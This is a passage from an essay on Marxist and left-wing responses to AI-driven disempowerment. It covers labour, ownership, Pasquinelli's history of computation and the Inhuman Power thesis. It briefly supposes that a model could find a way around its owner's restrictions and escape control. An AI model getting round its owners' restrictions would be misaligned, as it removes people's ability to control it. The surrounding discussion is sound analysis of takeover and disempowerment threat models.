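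The argument probably overstates the importance of need. Norway has had a large oil income since the 1970s and is still a democracy, most likely because it was one before it found the oil. Rich countries also look after many people who will never work again. Institutions can outlive the conditions that produced them, but Norway is only a partial test of this because its government still needs Norwegians to do most of the work.

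*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out another weakness in such scenarios, that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Ellul made much the same assumption about technique in general. If progress stalled while people were still doing a tenth of the essential jobs, those workers could bargain hard, as the mule spinners had, but everyone else might be no better off.

### Marxists on runaway AI

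Kulveit and colleagues write about humans losing power to AI. A Marxist will ask which humans, because most people have never directed the economy, and somebody owns the AI systems that would replace them. Many writers on the left therefore think that talk of runaway machines hides who owns them. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who does not write as a Marxist, said in a 2023 *New Yorker* essay that capitalism itself is the machine that will do whatever it takes to stop us turning it off.

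The Italian philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli argues in *The Eye of the Master* (2023) that the builders of AI have copied the organisation of labour more than the brain. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony produced mathematical tables by dividing the calculations into sums so simple that people with little training could do them. The English mathematician Charles Babbage then designed an engine to do the simple sums. In Pasquinelli's view, machine learning likewise takes over knowledge that many people have built up by working together. His account of the machine centres on the workers, unlike Marx's, which centres on the capitalist.

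This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI came from nowhere. It does not settle whether an AI system can escape control, because we cannot infer how a system will use its abilities from where they came from. A model whose abilities all come from human workers could still find a way around its owner's restrictions.

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, go further in *The AI Con* (2025). They are critics of the industry more than Marxists, and they treat predictions of doom as another kind of hype that makes the products sound powerful and draws attention away from surveillance and bad working conditions. Companies can profit from sounding dangerous, but a warning that helps business may still be true, and we can check it by looking at what the systems do.

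Other Marxists take seriously the idea that capital might escape everyone's control. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff criticise fellow leftists who dismiss AI as hype and those who expect automation to bring a pleasant life after capitalism. They argue that a machine with a general human ability to learn and work would have labour-power in Marx's sense, so capital could in principle exploit it as it exploits people. Capitalism could then continue without human workers. They think AI may make humanity obsolete unless a communist revolution prevents it.

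The idea has a precedent in a dispute about Marx. In 1905 the Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky claimed that capital could keep growing even if machines replaced all but one worker, because firms could sell machines to other firms that made machines. Most Marxists thought this absurd, because in Marx's theory an economy with almost no workers would produce almost no surplus-value, and so almost no profit.

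That objection still applies to *Inhuman Power*. Marx's worker owns his ability to work and sells it by the day, while a company would own an intelligent machine outright, as it owns a lathe. On Marx's terms, it is not obvious that such a machine could produce surplus-value. But this would not help the people it replaces. Even if Marx was right that capitalism cannot survive without workers, a company can dismiss its staff without considering the effect on profits in general, and its competitors will probably do the same.

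The three Marxists share much of the fear in *Gradual Disempowerment* and explain it in a similar way, by competition that no single owner can escape. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan, and they look for ways to measure and protect human influence, but the Marxists want to take AI away from capital. That would remove the pressure to replace people for profit, but a state that owned the machines might not need its citizens either. Soviet workers had little say even when the state needed them.

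Timing is also a problem for the revolution that *Inhuman Power* calls for. Marxists have usually expected workers to win because they can stop production. If AI systems did most of the work, a strike would stop very little, so the revolution would have to come while employers still needed workers.
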